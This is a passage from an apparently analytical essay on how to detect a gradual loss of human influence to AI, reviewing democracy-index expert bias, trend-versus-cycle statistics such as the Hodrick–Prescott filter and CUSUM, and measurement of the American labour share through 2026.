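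V-Dem lets experts revise their old scores every year, so Knutsen and colleagues checked whether the experts had been lowering those scores. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any of the relevant scores since 2019, and the changes were not systematically downwards. This does not rule out the false decline that Little and Meng suspect, because experts could create it by judging new years more harshly while leaving their old scores alone.

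Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the idea more directly with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts. Half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and half answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group gave their own country's democracy an average of 0.31 and the second 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the first group was significantly more pessimistic about restaurants in their country, at 0.63 against 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about the world does not distort experts' judgement of the subject they know. However, the difference in the democracy ratings is in the direction Little and Meng would predict, and one survey question is a weak substitute for years of alarming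 news. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for signs of the suspected bias in 19 rounds of surveys on American democracy and found none, though they say they could not test for it directly.

Little and Meng answered their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. They noted that none of these critics had disputed that electoral competition was holding up. If leaders had weakened people's rights, someone needed to explain why those leaders were not staying in power longer. One possibility they raised is that leaders are trying to weaken rights, but voters punish them for it.

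In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict three well-known democracy indices from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when worries about backsliding could not yet have affected the experts' scores. They then used the model to predict each index for later years.

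| Index (0 to 1) | Published: peak | Published: latest | Predicted from facts: peak | Predicted from facts: 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (electoral) | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

The observable facts therefore also point to a decline, but a very small one, and in V-Dem's case it starts five years later than in the expert ratings. Either the change took longer to appear in countable facts, or the experts reported a decline before it began, and the two series are not enough to tell which. For Freedom House, changes in method may explain much of the gap, since it reworded questions and hired many more analysts around 2006.

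Even V-Dem's ratings took eight years to show a statistically significant decline in democracy. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that the average country's score on the liberal democracy index is 10% below its 2012 peak, but that the decline has been statistically significant only since 2020. They also report that legislative checks on the American president lost a third of their score in 2025, while the electoral components stayed stable. That stability is less reassuring than it seems because, as the V-Dem Institute explains, experts rate election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, and the United States had none in 2025.

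Anyone who tries to measure people's influence over AI has to choose between counts and expert judgment. Decisions that carry a human signature are easy to count, but the count would stay the same if an official stopped reading what she signs. An expert who visited her office might notice, but might also give it a lower score than last time only because he had become more suspicious of AI. One precaution would be to have experts rate the same few old cases again every year. If their scores for those cases fall, their standards have changed.

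### Faster detection from the news

Yearly ratings arrive late, so some researchers look for signs of democratic erosion in newspapers. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends using data on individual events to follow how erosion and resistance develop, though it warns that such data are hard to combine into scores that can be compared across countries. Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues built a system that covers more than 170 countries, described in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*. The system compares the meaning of headlines with that of sample headlines about coups, evasions of term limits, attacks on the courts and similar events, then combines the results for each country and month. People check selected cases.

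The team trained the system on news from January 1989 to December 2014 and tested it on later news, up to October 2025. According to the Barcelona School of Economics, it beat methods that search for fixed keywords, catching more real events for a given rate of false alarms. The advantage matters most for subtle events such as pressure on judges, which journalists describe in many ways. But the school's summary gives no error rates, which matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose 20 of the 2,040 country-months in a year contain a real disruption. A system that caught 90% of them and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other months would produce 18 correct alarms and about 101 false ones.

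Detecting a loss of influence through the news also requires an event that a journalist thinks is worth reporting. Journalists will report that a judge has lost her post, but they probably won't report that a thousand officials have gradually stopped questioning a system's recommendations.

### The objection that people do notice

AI was a prominent public issue in 2026, which seems to contradict the idea that people would lose influence to it without noticing. Reuters (2026) reported that the American midterm elections in November "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout", but it mentioned this in passing and gave no data, so the size of the effect is unclear. The same report covered a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, urged the country to prepare for serious disruption to jobs, although AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. The Federal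 Reserve's chairman had also appointed a task force on AI and the economy. This is evidence against a strong version of policy myopia, since officials were preparing for a problem before it had become a crisis.

People can notice AI without noticing that they are losing influence. A voter may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on her electricity bill without asking who decides whether she gets a mortgage. An automated decision may go against someone who never learns that AI made it. Barr warned about jobs, inequality and market power, which affect people's influence but are distinct from it.

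Public concern is also a poor guide to the size of a loss. In the survey by Marquardt and colleagues, 88% of experts thought global democracy had declined over the past decade, but that percentage would be much the same whether the decline was small or large.

The backlash may be evidence that people still have influence. If voters who dislike the data-centre build-out can replace their representatives and get the policy changed, explicit control still works. If the policy stays the same after they elect new representatives, gradual disempowerment becomes more plausible, though these voters might have lost to a larger group who wanted the data centres.

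## Separating a lasting shift from the business cycle

Even people who watch the right figures may be unable to tell for years whether a fall is lasting. Take a yearly indicator that reads 60, 59, 58 and 57. Cyclical change reverses when the economy recovers, and structural change does not, but both can produce these four numbers. Economists describe such a series as a sum,

$$y_t = \tau_t + c_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

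where $y_t$ is the reading in year $t$, $\tau_t$ is the trend, $c_t$ is the cycle and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, such as sampling error in a survey. Nobody observes the three parts, only their total. The trend may have stayed at 60 while a recession took off 1, 2 and then 3 points. Or the trend may have fallen by a point a year with no recession at all. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, as does any mixture of them.

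Later measurements would help tell the two apart, because the effect of a recession should fade and the effect of a structural change should not. An analyst who wants an answer sooner has to make assumptions, usually that trends move smoothly and cycles die out within a few years. The analyst will then mistake a long slump for a lasting shift, or an abrupt structural change for part of the cycle.

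### Why the newest figures are the hardest to read

The most popular way of splitting a series is the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend that minimises

$$\sum_t (y_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \big[(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})-(\tau_{t-1}-\tau_{t-2})\big]^2.$$

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. If $\lambda$ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the trend is nearly a straight line. Economists nearly always set $\lambda$ to 1,600 for quarterly data.

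The filter estimates the trend at each date using readings from before and after it. At the end of a series there are no later readings, so the filter gives more weight to the newest one. With $\lambda$ at 1,600, a reading in the middle of a long series has a weight of about 6% in its own trend value, while the newest reading has a weight of about 20%. Because of this end-point problem, a recession that has just begun pulls down the estimated trend.

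Hamilton's *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018) illustrates the problem with American share prices. When he applied the filter to the whole series, the trend was nearly flat through the 2000s, and the crash of 2008 looked like part of a cycle. But the trend itself fell during the recession when the filter used only the data available at each date. An observer in early 2009, not knowing that prices were about to rise sharply, would have judged much of the drop to be permanent.

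The filter can also create cycles that do not exist. Hamilton shows that it extracts smooth, predictable swings even from a random walk, which has no cycle because each change is independent of the previous ones. Someone who filtered an indicator of human influence could see such a swing and wrongly conclude that a lasting fall was about to reverse.

As an alternative, Hamilton suggests forecasting each quarter's value from four consecutive readings, the latest two years old, and treating the forecast error as the cycle. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton's paper, replies that this method has the same main faults. It also adds patterns of its own to the estimated cycle, and somebody still has to choose the two-year horizon. Its trend lags behind the data by construction, which makes it harder to detect a change early.

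Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, studied the output gap, which is the difference between a country's actual output and its trend. They applied eight methods of removing the trend to the American figures as published in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, then compared each estimate with the one the same method gave using data from 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Depending on the method, the first estimate had the wrong sign in 22% to 49% of quarters, showing the economy below trend when the later estimate showed it above, or the reverse. For the bottom of the 1975 recession, a straight-line trend first gave an extreme shortfall in output, but the same method gave a gap of roughly zero with the data from 2000.

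Better data would not have solved the problem. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the typical revision was 1.8 percentage points, but corrections to the published output figures accounted for only about 0.7 points when Orphanides and van Norden measured them separately. Most of the rest came from adding data on later periods. Including inflation data did not make the estimates more reliable either, because the larger models had more quantities to estimate. The errors also faded slowly. With a curved trend, the method whose errors lasted longest, an error would take about four years to halve.

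These results concern output, which statisticians have measured carefully for decades. An indicator of human influence would probably have a shorter history covering fewer cycles, so there is little reason to expect its newest readings to be easier to classify as lasting or cyclical.

### How long a slow drift takes to detect

Even without a business cycle, noise alone can hide a slow change for a long time. An analyst who fits a straight line to $n$ yearly readings, with independent noise of standard deviation $s$, gets a slope whose standard error is

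$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

A common standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. The test finds a drift in 5% of cases where there is none, and in 80% of cases where there is a real drift of the given size. To meet this standard, the true slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power).

Suppose $s$ is 1 percentage point and the drift is 0.15 points a year. With 16 readings, 2.8 standard errors come to 0.152, slightly more than the drift, and with 17 they come to 0.139. The detection delay is therefore about 17 years, by which time the indicator has drifted by 2.4 points. A drift of 0.5 points a year takes about 8 years to detect.

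Real economic noise is rarely independent from year to year, because a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Such autocorrelation means that each new reading adds less information. If it quadruples the variance of the slope, the standard error doubles and the delays grow by about half:

| Drift per year | Independent noise | Variance quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 17 years | 26 years |
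| 0.5 points | 8 years | 12 years |

In a long series, a correlation of 0.6 between one year's noise and the next quadruples the variance. The effect is smaller in a short series.

The table's figures also assume that the size of the noise is known. Estimating it from the same few readings would raise the 8 years to about 9. The figures further assume a linear drift, a known start date and a single test. They leave out earlier data, which could shorten the detection time. If a long stable record had fixed the starting level exactly, 10 years would be enough to detect the slower drift with independent noise.

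After only ten years, the test in the first row has little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting the drift, so a report of "no significant trend" would be very weak evidence that nothing had changed. Monthly figures would allow earlier detection only if they added new information, and twelve readings from the same recession are not much more informative than one.

### Checking every year without crying wolf

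An agency that monitors an indicator won't wait 17 years and then test once. It will look at every new figure, and if it runs a 5% test each time, false alarms will pile up. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this situation in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, a paper about quality control in factories. The rule, now known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), adds up small deviations until they amount to something. To watch for a fall:

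1. Choose a target $m$, the level the indicator should have if nothing has changed.
2. Choose an allowance $k$, a shortfall small enough to ignore, and a threshold $h$.
3. Start with $S_0 = 0$. Each year, compute $S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + (m - y_t) - k)$.
4. Raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$.

For example, suppose the target is 60, the noise is 1 point, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. The yearly readings are 59.2, 60.4, 58.9, 58.6, 59.1, 58.3, 58.8 and 58.9. The sum after each reading is 0.3, 0, 0.6, 1.5, 1.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 4.4, so the alarm comes in the eighth year. No reading was more than 1.7 points below the target, so none would have looked alarming by itself.

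A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The figures below are approximate and again assume independent noise of 1 point and an allowance of 0.5. The last column leaves out the noise.

| Threshold $h$ | Average years between false alarms | Average delay after a sudden 1-point fall | Delay for a drift of 0.15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 10 |
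| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 12 |

A single recession can trigger a false alarm, even if the expected average is only one every 338 years. If the indicator spends three years 2 points below target, the sum reaches 4.5 and the alarm goes off, even if the indicator later recovers completely. The agency could raise the threshold or subtract an estimate of the cycle first, but that estimate is least reliable for the newest readings.

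The choice of target matters just as much. An agency might reset it each year to the average of the previous five readings to keep it up to date, but the baseline would then shift with the indicator. With a drift of 0.15 points a year, the indicator would sit on average only 0.45 points below its target. That is less than the allowance, so the sum would have no tendency to grow however long the drift went on.

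Structural-break tests check whether a series changed at some past date. The analyst fits one line to the readings before the date and another to those after it, then checks whether the two lines fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain. If she does not know the date in advance, she tries many and keeps the one that gives the best fit, so she needs stronger evidence to conclude that there was a break. For a change in a single coefficient, the test statistic has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8. Analysts usually also exclude the first and last 15% of the series as possible break dates, because a line fitted to two or three points is unreliable. In a 40-year series, this means the test cannot identify a break in the last six years.

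Even a large break in a trend can take years to establish. American output growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden judged that an economist could not reasonably have included the break in a trend before 1977. Their most reliable method, which gave the wrong sign in 22% of quarters, included this break and treated its date as known. AI adoption may have no such date. A break test can still pick a date out of a gradual change, and that date is easy to mistake for the date of an event.

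### When recessions cause the lasting change

Removing the business cycle to see the trend works badly if recessions themselves produce lasting change. A firm loses far fewer sales by reorganising when demand is low than when its order books are full. It may also lay off clerks because of the recession, then find that it can install software instead of rehiring them.

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found this pattern in American routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, which follow set procedures and are relatively easy to automate. Essentially all the loss of routine employment happened in downturns. Gaggl and Kaufmann report that an earlier version of the paper put the share at 92% since the mid-1980s, counting losses within a 12-month window of a recession. Jaimovich and Siu argue that this also explains "jobless recoveries", in which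 output recovers faster than employment after a recession.

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, tested the idea with a formal model. They sorted 21 groups of occupations only by how their employment moved between 1976 and 2013, and the two resulting clusters closely matched routine and non-routine work. Until around 1990, the routine cluster's underlying employment, relative to population, grew by 0.16% a quarter in expansions and shrank by 0.7% a quarter in recessions. After that, it shrank by 0.03% a quarter in expansions and by 1.24% a quarter in recessions.

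At those rates, a cycle with eight years of expansion and one year of recession would have added about 2% to routine employment before 1990 and removed about 6% after 1990, with more than four-fifths of the loss falling in the recession year. On a chart, one of these later cycles looks like an ordinary slump followed by a disappointing recovery, and the stepwise decline becomes obvious only after two or three cycles. Gaggl and Kaufmann assumed there could be at most one break, at a turning point in the business cycle, partly on the basis of a chart of the same employment patterns. Their result is therefore less independent of Jaimovich and Siu's than it might seem.

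Critics have questioned how much of this is due to technology. According to Foote and Ryan's *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, middle-skill jobs have traditionally been more cyclical than others, partly because they are concentrated in volatile industries. A steep fall in such jobs during a recession is therefore not by itself a sign of automation. Foote and Ryan also found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time.

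Evidence from other countries poses a more serious challenge. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Their American data matched Jaimovich and Siu's findings. In the other countries, however, employment recoveries had not become significantly slower after 1985, and industries that relied on routine work did no worse than the rest, even though those countries also had computers and industrial robots. They conclude that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States, and that explanations specific to America, such as its labour-market institutions, deserve more attention. Their yearly data may blur the timing of some recessions, but were detailed enough to show the American pattern.

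Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with cities that it hit less. In the hard-hit cities, advertisements became about 5 percentage points (16%) more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for cognitive and computer skills. Most of the difference remained in 2015, when local job markets had largely recovered. The firms that had raised their requirements early in the recovery accounted for this persistence, and firms that invested more in computers and other equipment were also more likely to raise them. Hershbein and Kahn take this as evidence that the recession sped up a lasting change in how firms produce.

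Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016), in *Downskilling*, used advertisements from the same company but emphasised the effect of the business cycle. When many people are looking for work, an employer can ask for a degree simply because graduates will apply. The share of advertisements requiring one rose by more than 10 percentage points from 2007 to 2010, then fell as job markets recovered. Each one-point drop in local unemployment was associated with a fall of about 0.27 points in that share. To test whether the job market was the cause, Modestino and colleagues looked at places where a shale gas boom had made workers scarce. Employers there lowered their requirements even in industries unrelated to gas, such as timber.

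The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Modestino and colleagues attribute up to 20% of the total rise in requirements to the business cycle and find that this part reversed. The rest could include the lasting change that Hershbein and Kahn describe, though technology need not account for all of it. In 2010, nobody could have separated the temporary part from the lasting part using the rise alone.

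Standard methods of separating trend from cycle assume that shocks to the trend are unrelated to shocks to the cycle, as does the statistical justification for the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If firms automate because of recessions, that assumption is false. An analyst who drops it can often split the same series in several ways that fit about equally well, and has to choose between them by making another assumption, such as how quickly cycles fade. If a firm replaces its clerks with software during a recession, it may not make sense to ask what share of the lost jobs was cyclical, because the firm might have kept the clerks for another five years without the recession and would have rehired them without the software.

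### Warning signals before a tipping point

Some ecologists and climate scientists hope to detect certain changes before they happen. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, reviewed evidence that systems close to a tipping point recover more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model shows what to look for. If $x_t$ is the distance from the normal level and

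$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

then a fraction $\varphi$ of each disturbance is left after a year. With $\varphi = 0.5$, about an eighth of a shock remains after three years. With $\varphi = 0.9$, nearly three-quarters does. The variance of $x$ is $1/(1-\varphi^2)$ times that of the shocks, so it rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times as $\varphi$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. A system approaching a tipping point should therefore show growing autocorrelation and growing swings.

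Parts of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis involve tipping points. If losses of human influence in the economy and in politics reinforce each other, disturbances should take longer to fade as the feedback approaches the strength at which losses keep growing on their own. A profession could also have a skill level below which it cannot recover without outside help.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that the usual way of testing early warning signals is biased. Researchers had often looked for the signals in historical records of systems that were known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, some of which collapsed by chance. The common warning signals appeared more often than they should have in the systems that collapsed. This is plausibly because a run of shocks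 in the same direction pushed those systems to the edge of collapse, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Finding the signals before past collapses is therefore weak evidence of how often they would give false alarms in a system whose future is unknown.

Yearly social data also provide too few readings to estimate $\varphi$ precisely. With 30 readings, the standard error is roughly 0.15, so comparing one 30-year period with the next could easily miss a rise in $\varphi$ from 0.5 to 0.7.

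A smooth drift may not produce any signal of this kind. The normal level itself can move by 0.15 points a year while the indicator returns to it as quickly as ever, leaving both $\varphi$ and the size of the swings unchanged. An insurer that hands over 2% more of its claims decisions to AI each year may never pass a threshold at which the change becomes abrupt, so the absence of warning signals would not be reassuring. An analyst can also get a false signal by removing the drift imperfectly, because any drift left in the data looks like rising autocorrelation.

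### Comparisons and predictions made in advance

A recession that affects two groups equally disappears when an analyst subtracts one from the other, so she could track the gap between occupations with high and low AI exposure. Suppose each group's series has noise of 1 point, independent from year to year, and the correlation between the two groups' noise is 0.9. The noise in the gap is then only about 0.45 points, and a drift of 0.15 points a year in the exposed group would take about 10 years to detect, instead of 17 using that group's series alone. At a correlation of 0.5 the comparison would be no better than the single series, and below that it would be worse.

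Exposed groups may be more sensitive to recessions for reasons unrelated to AI, as Foote and Ryan's finding about middle-skill jobs suggests. If a typical recession removes 6% of exposed jobs and 4% of the others, a gap of 2 percentage points will open up even if AI has no effect. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how the same groups fared in earlier recessions and subtracting the usual difference. Comparing countries also helps to rule out local causes. The American figures alone made technology look like a good explanation of jobless recoveries, but figures from the other 16 countries cast doubt on it.

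Subtraction misses any effect that AI has on both groups, as does a comparison between countries that use AI heavily and countries that use it lightly. Subtraction is therefore better for detecting an effect of AI than for measuring its total size.

Analysts can also say in advance what would count as a lasting shift. Orphanides and van Norden's eight methods often gave different results for the same quarter, so anyone who chooses a method after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the answer they prefer. A useful prediction would specify the series, comparison group, method, date and size of the effect, and whether it refers to first published or revised figures.

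Both hypotheses predict that exposed jobs will fall in the next recession, so the fall can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for the recovery. Someone who expects a structural change might predict that, two years after output regains its old peak, exposed employment will still be at least 3% further below its old level than unexposed employment is, after allowing for the usual difference. Someone who expects a cyclical change would predict that the gap will have closed. If both record their predictions before the recession starts, neither can later explain away the result by choosing a different trend.

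## The labour share of income

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income or output that people receive for their work. It became the first candidate for tracking gradual disempowerment because employers mostly pay people whose work they need, and implicit alignment depends on that need. If AI took over the work, the share would probably fall. Quarterly American figures also go back to 1947, so an analyst can compare several business cycles.

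American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Another common measure, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6%. At that rate, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

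### What the two figures count

Gross domestic income is all the income that production in a country generates, including wages, profits, rent, interest and taxes on products. In theory it equals gross domestic product (GDP). The 49.6% figure is a share of this total and counts only employees' pay as labour income, so a self-employed plumber's earnings are part of the total but not of labour income. The 52.7% figure covers about three-quarters of GDP, because it leaves out government, non-profit organisations, farms and owner-occupied housing. Its labour income includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working.

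It is hard to estimate how much of self-employed people's income comes from labour. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, gives the example of an Uber driver, whose income is partly pay for driving and partly a return on owning the car. Tax records do not show the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed have the same labour income per hour as employees in their sector. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income divides between labour and capital in the same proportions as in other businesses.

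Suppose a consultant makes $100 an hour in a sector where employees average $40 and the labour share is 60%. The bureau's method counts $40 of her income as pay, and the other method counts $60. If her income rises to $120 while employees' pay stays the same, the bureau's method treats the entire increase as capital income, although she does the same work. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, estimates that the part of self-employment income the bureau assigns to capital has risen from under a fifth in 1990 to about half.

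Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and buildings, also affects the labour share because most series include it in total income. As firms buy more software and computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, depreciation makes up more of that income, and the labour share falls even if owners are no better off. AI chips could have the same effect.

Karabarbounis reproduces the American accounts for 2019, when GDP was $21,521 billion and employees received $11,448 billion. Those accounts yield very different labour shares:

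| Labour income | Divided by | Share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | GDP | 53.2% |
| Employees' pay and all self-employment income | GDP | 60.4% |
| Employees' pay | GDP less production taxes and self-employment income | 61.9% |
| Employees' pay | GDP less depreciation | 63.5% |
| Employees' pay | GDP less all three | 76.3% |

A low labour share is therefore weak evidence of anything. Changes in the share are more informative, but they too can depend on how it is measured. DiSalvo and York remove depreciation and taxes and find that employees received 68.3% of net income in the second quarter of 2026, close to the 69% of the late 1940s but well below the 75% of the 1970s. They conclude that the labour share rose and then fell back to about where it started, and that it is not at an unprecedented low.

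Comparing today's labour share with that of the 1940s makes today's look better than it should, because far more people worked for themselves then, often on farms. Self-employment income was about 18% of net income in the late 1940s and is 9.1% now. If half of it is pay for work, labour's share has fallen from about 78% to about 73%. In DiSalvo and York's own figures, the part that clearly goes to capital rose from about 13% to 22.6%. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over* also subtracts depreciation, gets a labour share of 64.3%, and still finds it historically low.

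### How much the latest figures move

The bureau's figures for 2026 have changed repeatedly since it first published them:

| Quarter of 2026 | May | June | September | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | | about 54.0% | |
| Second | | | 52.8% | about 53.4% | |
| Third | | | | 53.0% | 52.7% |

Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the first figure in the table. The two approximate values come from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The page gives the share as an index, and the 53.0% for the third quarter is that index converted to a percentage.

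Most of the June revision came from pay in late 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of hourly pay growth in that year's fourth quarter from an annual rate of 6.3% to 3.7%, which lowered the level of pay by about 0.6% and the labour share by about 0.3 points. Slower pay growth in early 2026 accounts for most of the rest. The annual update of the national accounts, which changed the data back to 2021, then restored most of what the first quarter had lost. The update also raised the second quarter's figure, which is why the Bureau could call 53.0% a record low in November after publishing 52.8% in September.

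These revisions are large compared with the long-run trend. Scheid (2026) gives an average labour share of 62.4% for the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, a fall of about 0.18 points a year. Karabarbounis's measure for the whole economy fell by around 7 points between the Second World War and 2022, or just under 0.1 points a year. The June revision of 0.4 points was therefore as large as two to four years of decline at these rates. Ordinary revisions also matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its third estimate of quarterly productivity growth differs from its first by between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time. If hourly pay stays the same, a revision at either end of that range moves the quarter's labour share by 0.15 to 0.2 points.

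The fall over the past year is harder to dismiss. On the restated figures, the share has dropped 1.2 points in a year, from about 53.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Revisions like those of 2026 could halve that drop but would not erase it. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) shows the other measure falling too, from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025 and 49.6% in the latest quarter.

A simple identity helps to explain the drop. The economics newsletter econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives it as

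$$\text{growth of labour share} = \text{growth of hourly pay} - \text{inflation} - \text{growth of productivity}.$$

Over the year, hourly pay rose 4.2%, output per hour rose 2.4%, and the prices businesses charged rose about 4%. The labour share therefore fell by about 2.2%, or 1.2 percentage points. Hourly pay still grew by 0.7% after consumer inflation.

Inflation may have caused part of the fall, since employers usually adjust pay more slowly than prices. Real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of about 3% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September figures. If inflation slows and pay catches up, the labour share should partly recover. Tariffs can cause a similar false alarm. As DiSalvo and York note, tariff revenue counts as non-labour income, although it goes to the government rather than to owners of capital.

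### Owners who take their pay as profit

Someone who owns and works at a small company can often choose whether to call her income wages or profit, and tax law affects which is cheaper. Before 1986, most American companies were C corporations, which pay corporate tax on their profits, so their owners could avoid that tax by paying themselves wages. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made it more attractive to run a business as a "pass-through", whose profits go directly onto the owners' personal tax returns. In an S corporation, one kind of pass-through, owners save payroll taxes by taking profit instead of wages.

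In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the decline in the labour share came from relabelling pay as profit. They followed 183,000 firms that changed from C to S corporations between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the change, reported labour payments fell by 2.29% of sales and profits rose by a corresponding amount. Smith and colleagues treat the difference as relabelled pay, because no firm would reorganise its production that abruptly just because its tax status changed. The effect was smaller in larger firms, and averaged 1.22% of sales when weighted by firm size.

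Adding this pay back raises the corporate labour share in 2017 by 0.89 percentage points. Smith and colleagues also corrected for partnerships such as law firms and consultancies. National accounts place these outside the corporate sector, so as labour-intensive businesses became partnerships, the average labour share of the remaining corporations fell. Treating the partnerships as corporations adds another 0.79 points. The official corporate share fell from 62.9% to 57.9% between 1978 and 2017, and the two corrections remove 32% of that fall. All of the remaining decline happened after the early 2000s.

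This is good evidence that a substantial part of the long decline reflects reclassification rather than a real fall, but it leaves about 3.4 points unexplained, and the data end in 2017. econjared reports that two of the researchers, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, again attribute about a third of the decline to reclassification in later work. A constant bias would not produce new changes, so this one could explain the past year's fall only if it had kept growing, and nothing in the published estimates suggests that it grew by anything like a point in 2026.

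Pay in company shares causes a related problem. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) explains that when shares received as pay rise in value, tax rules may count part of the gain as capital income. An AI company that pays its engineers largely in shares could therefore make them rich while lowering the measured labour share.

### The fall since the pandemic

Four researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether the decline since 2020 is a new phenomenon. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, published in June 2026 on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, they compared it with earlier declines in two ways.

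They first lined up five business cycles since 1979 at the point where unemployment was lowest, and traced the labour share from there. In the cycles before 2000, the share rose during the recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. The pandemic cycle looked more like the older ones, with a sharp rise, a modest decline, then a levelling off, but the share ended 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. If the older pattern holds, the share should rise again, but only after a longer expansion.

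The second comparison concerned industries. The national share can fall because each industry pays out less of its output to workers, or because production moves towards industries that rely less on labour. If industry $i$ has a fraction $w_i$ of output and a labour share $s_i$, a standard way to separate the two is

$$\Delta S = \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta w_i,$$

where bars mark averages of the first and last year. Imagine two equally large industries with labour shares of 80% and 40%, so that the national share is 60%. It drops to 56% if both industries cut their shares by 4 points, and also if the first shrinks to two-fifths of output. The first sum captures the former case, and the second sum the latter.

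The researchers applied this method to wages and salaries, excluding benefits, for 1999–2004, 2007–12 and 2019–24. In all three periods, changes within industries accounted for essentially all of the decline. The pandemic moved production between the fourteen sectors they examined, but this movement spiked and then subsided, whereas after the two earlier recessions it kept growing. They conclude that the recent decline resembles earlier ones in both respects, with little evidence that it will develop differently.

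This weakens the case for a break caused by AI but does not rule one out. AI that replaced clerks in banks, shops and hospitals would lower labour shares within industries, which is where the researchers found the decline. The fourteen sectors are also broad, so a shift from small shops to a highly automated retail chain counts as a change within retail. The industry figures stop in 2024, and the labour share has dropped noticeably since the period when it seemed to level off. Even if this decline resembles past ones, it may not reverse, because the losses of the 2000s never did.

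### Rival explanations

Karabarbounis estimates that the world's labour share has fallen by roughly 6 percentage points since 1980, with declines in most European and Asian countries and in emerging markets. International accounts do not report self-employment income separately, so he recommends comparing corporate sectors, which also avoids differences in housing and government. The breadth of the decline is evidence against purely American causes, such as the 1986 tax reform, being the main explanation everywhere. It is less useful for separating the effects of technology from those of globalisation, since both affected most countries over the same decades.

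Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause. Computers and automation became cheaper and more capable, so firms used more of them in place of workers. He acknowledges that other economists may disagree and that the candidate causes are intertwined.

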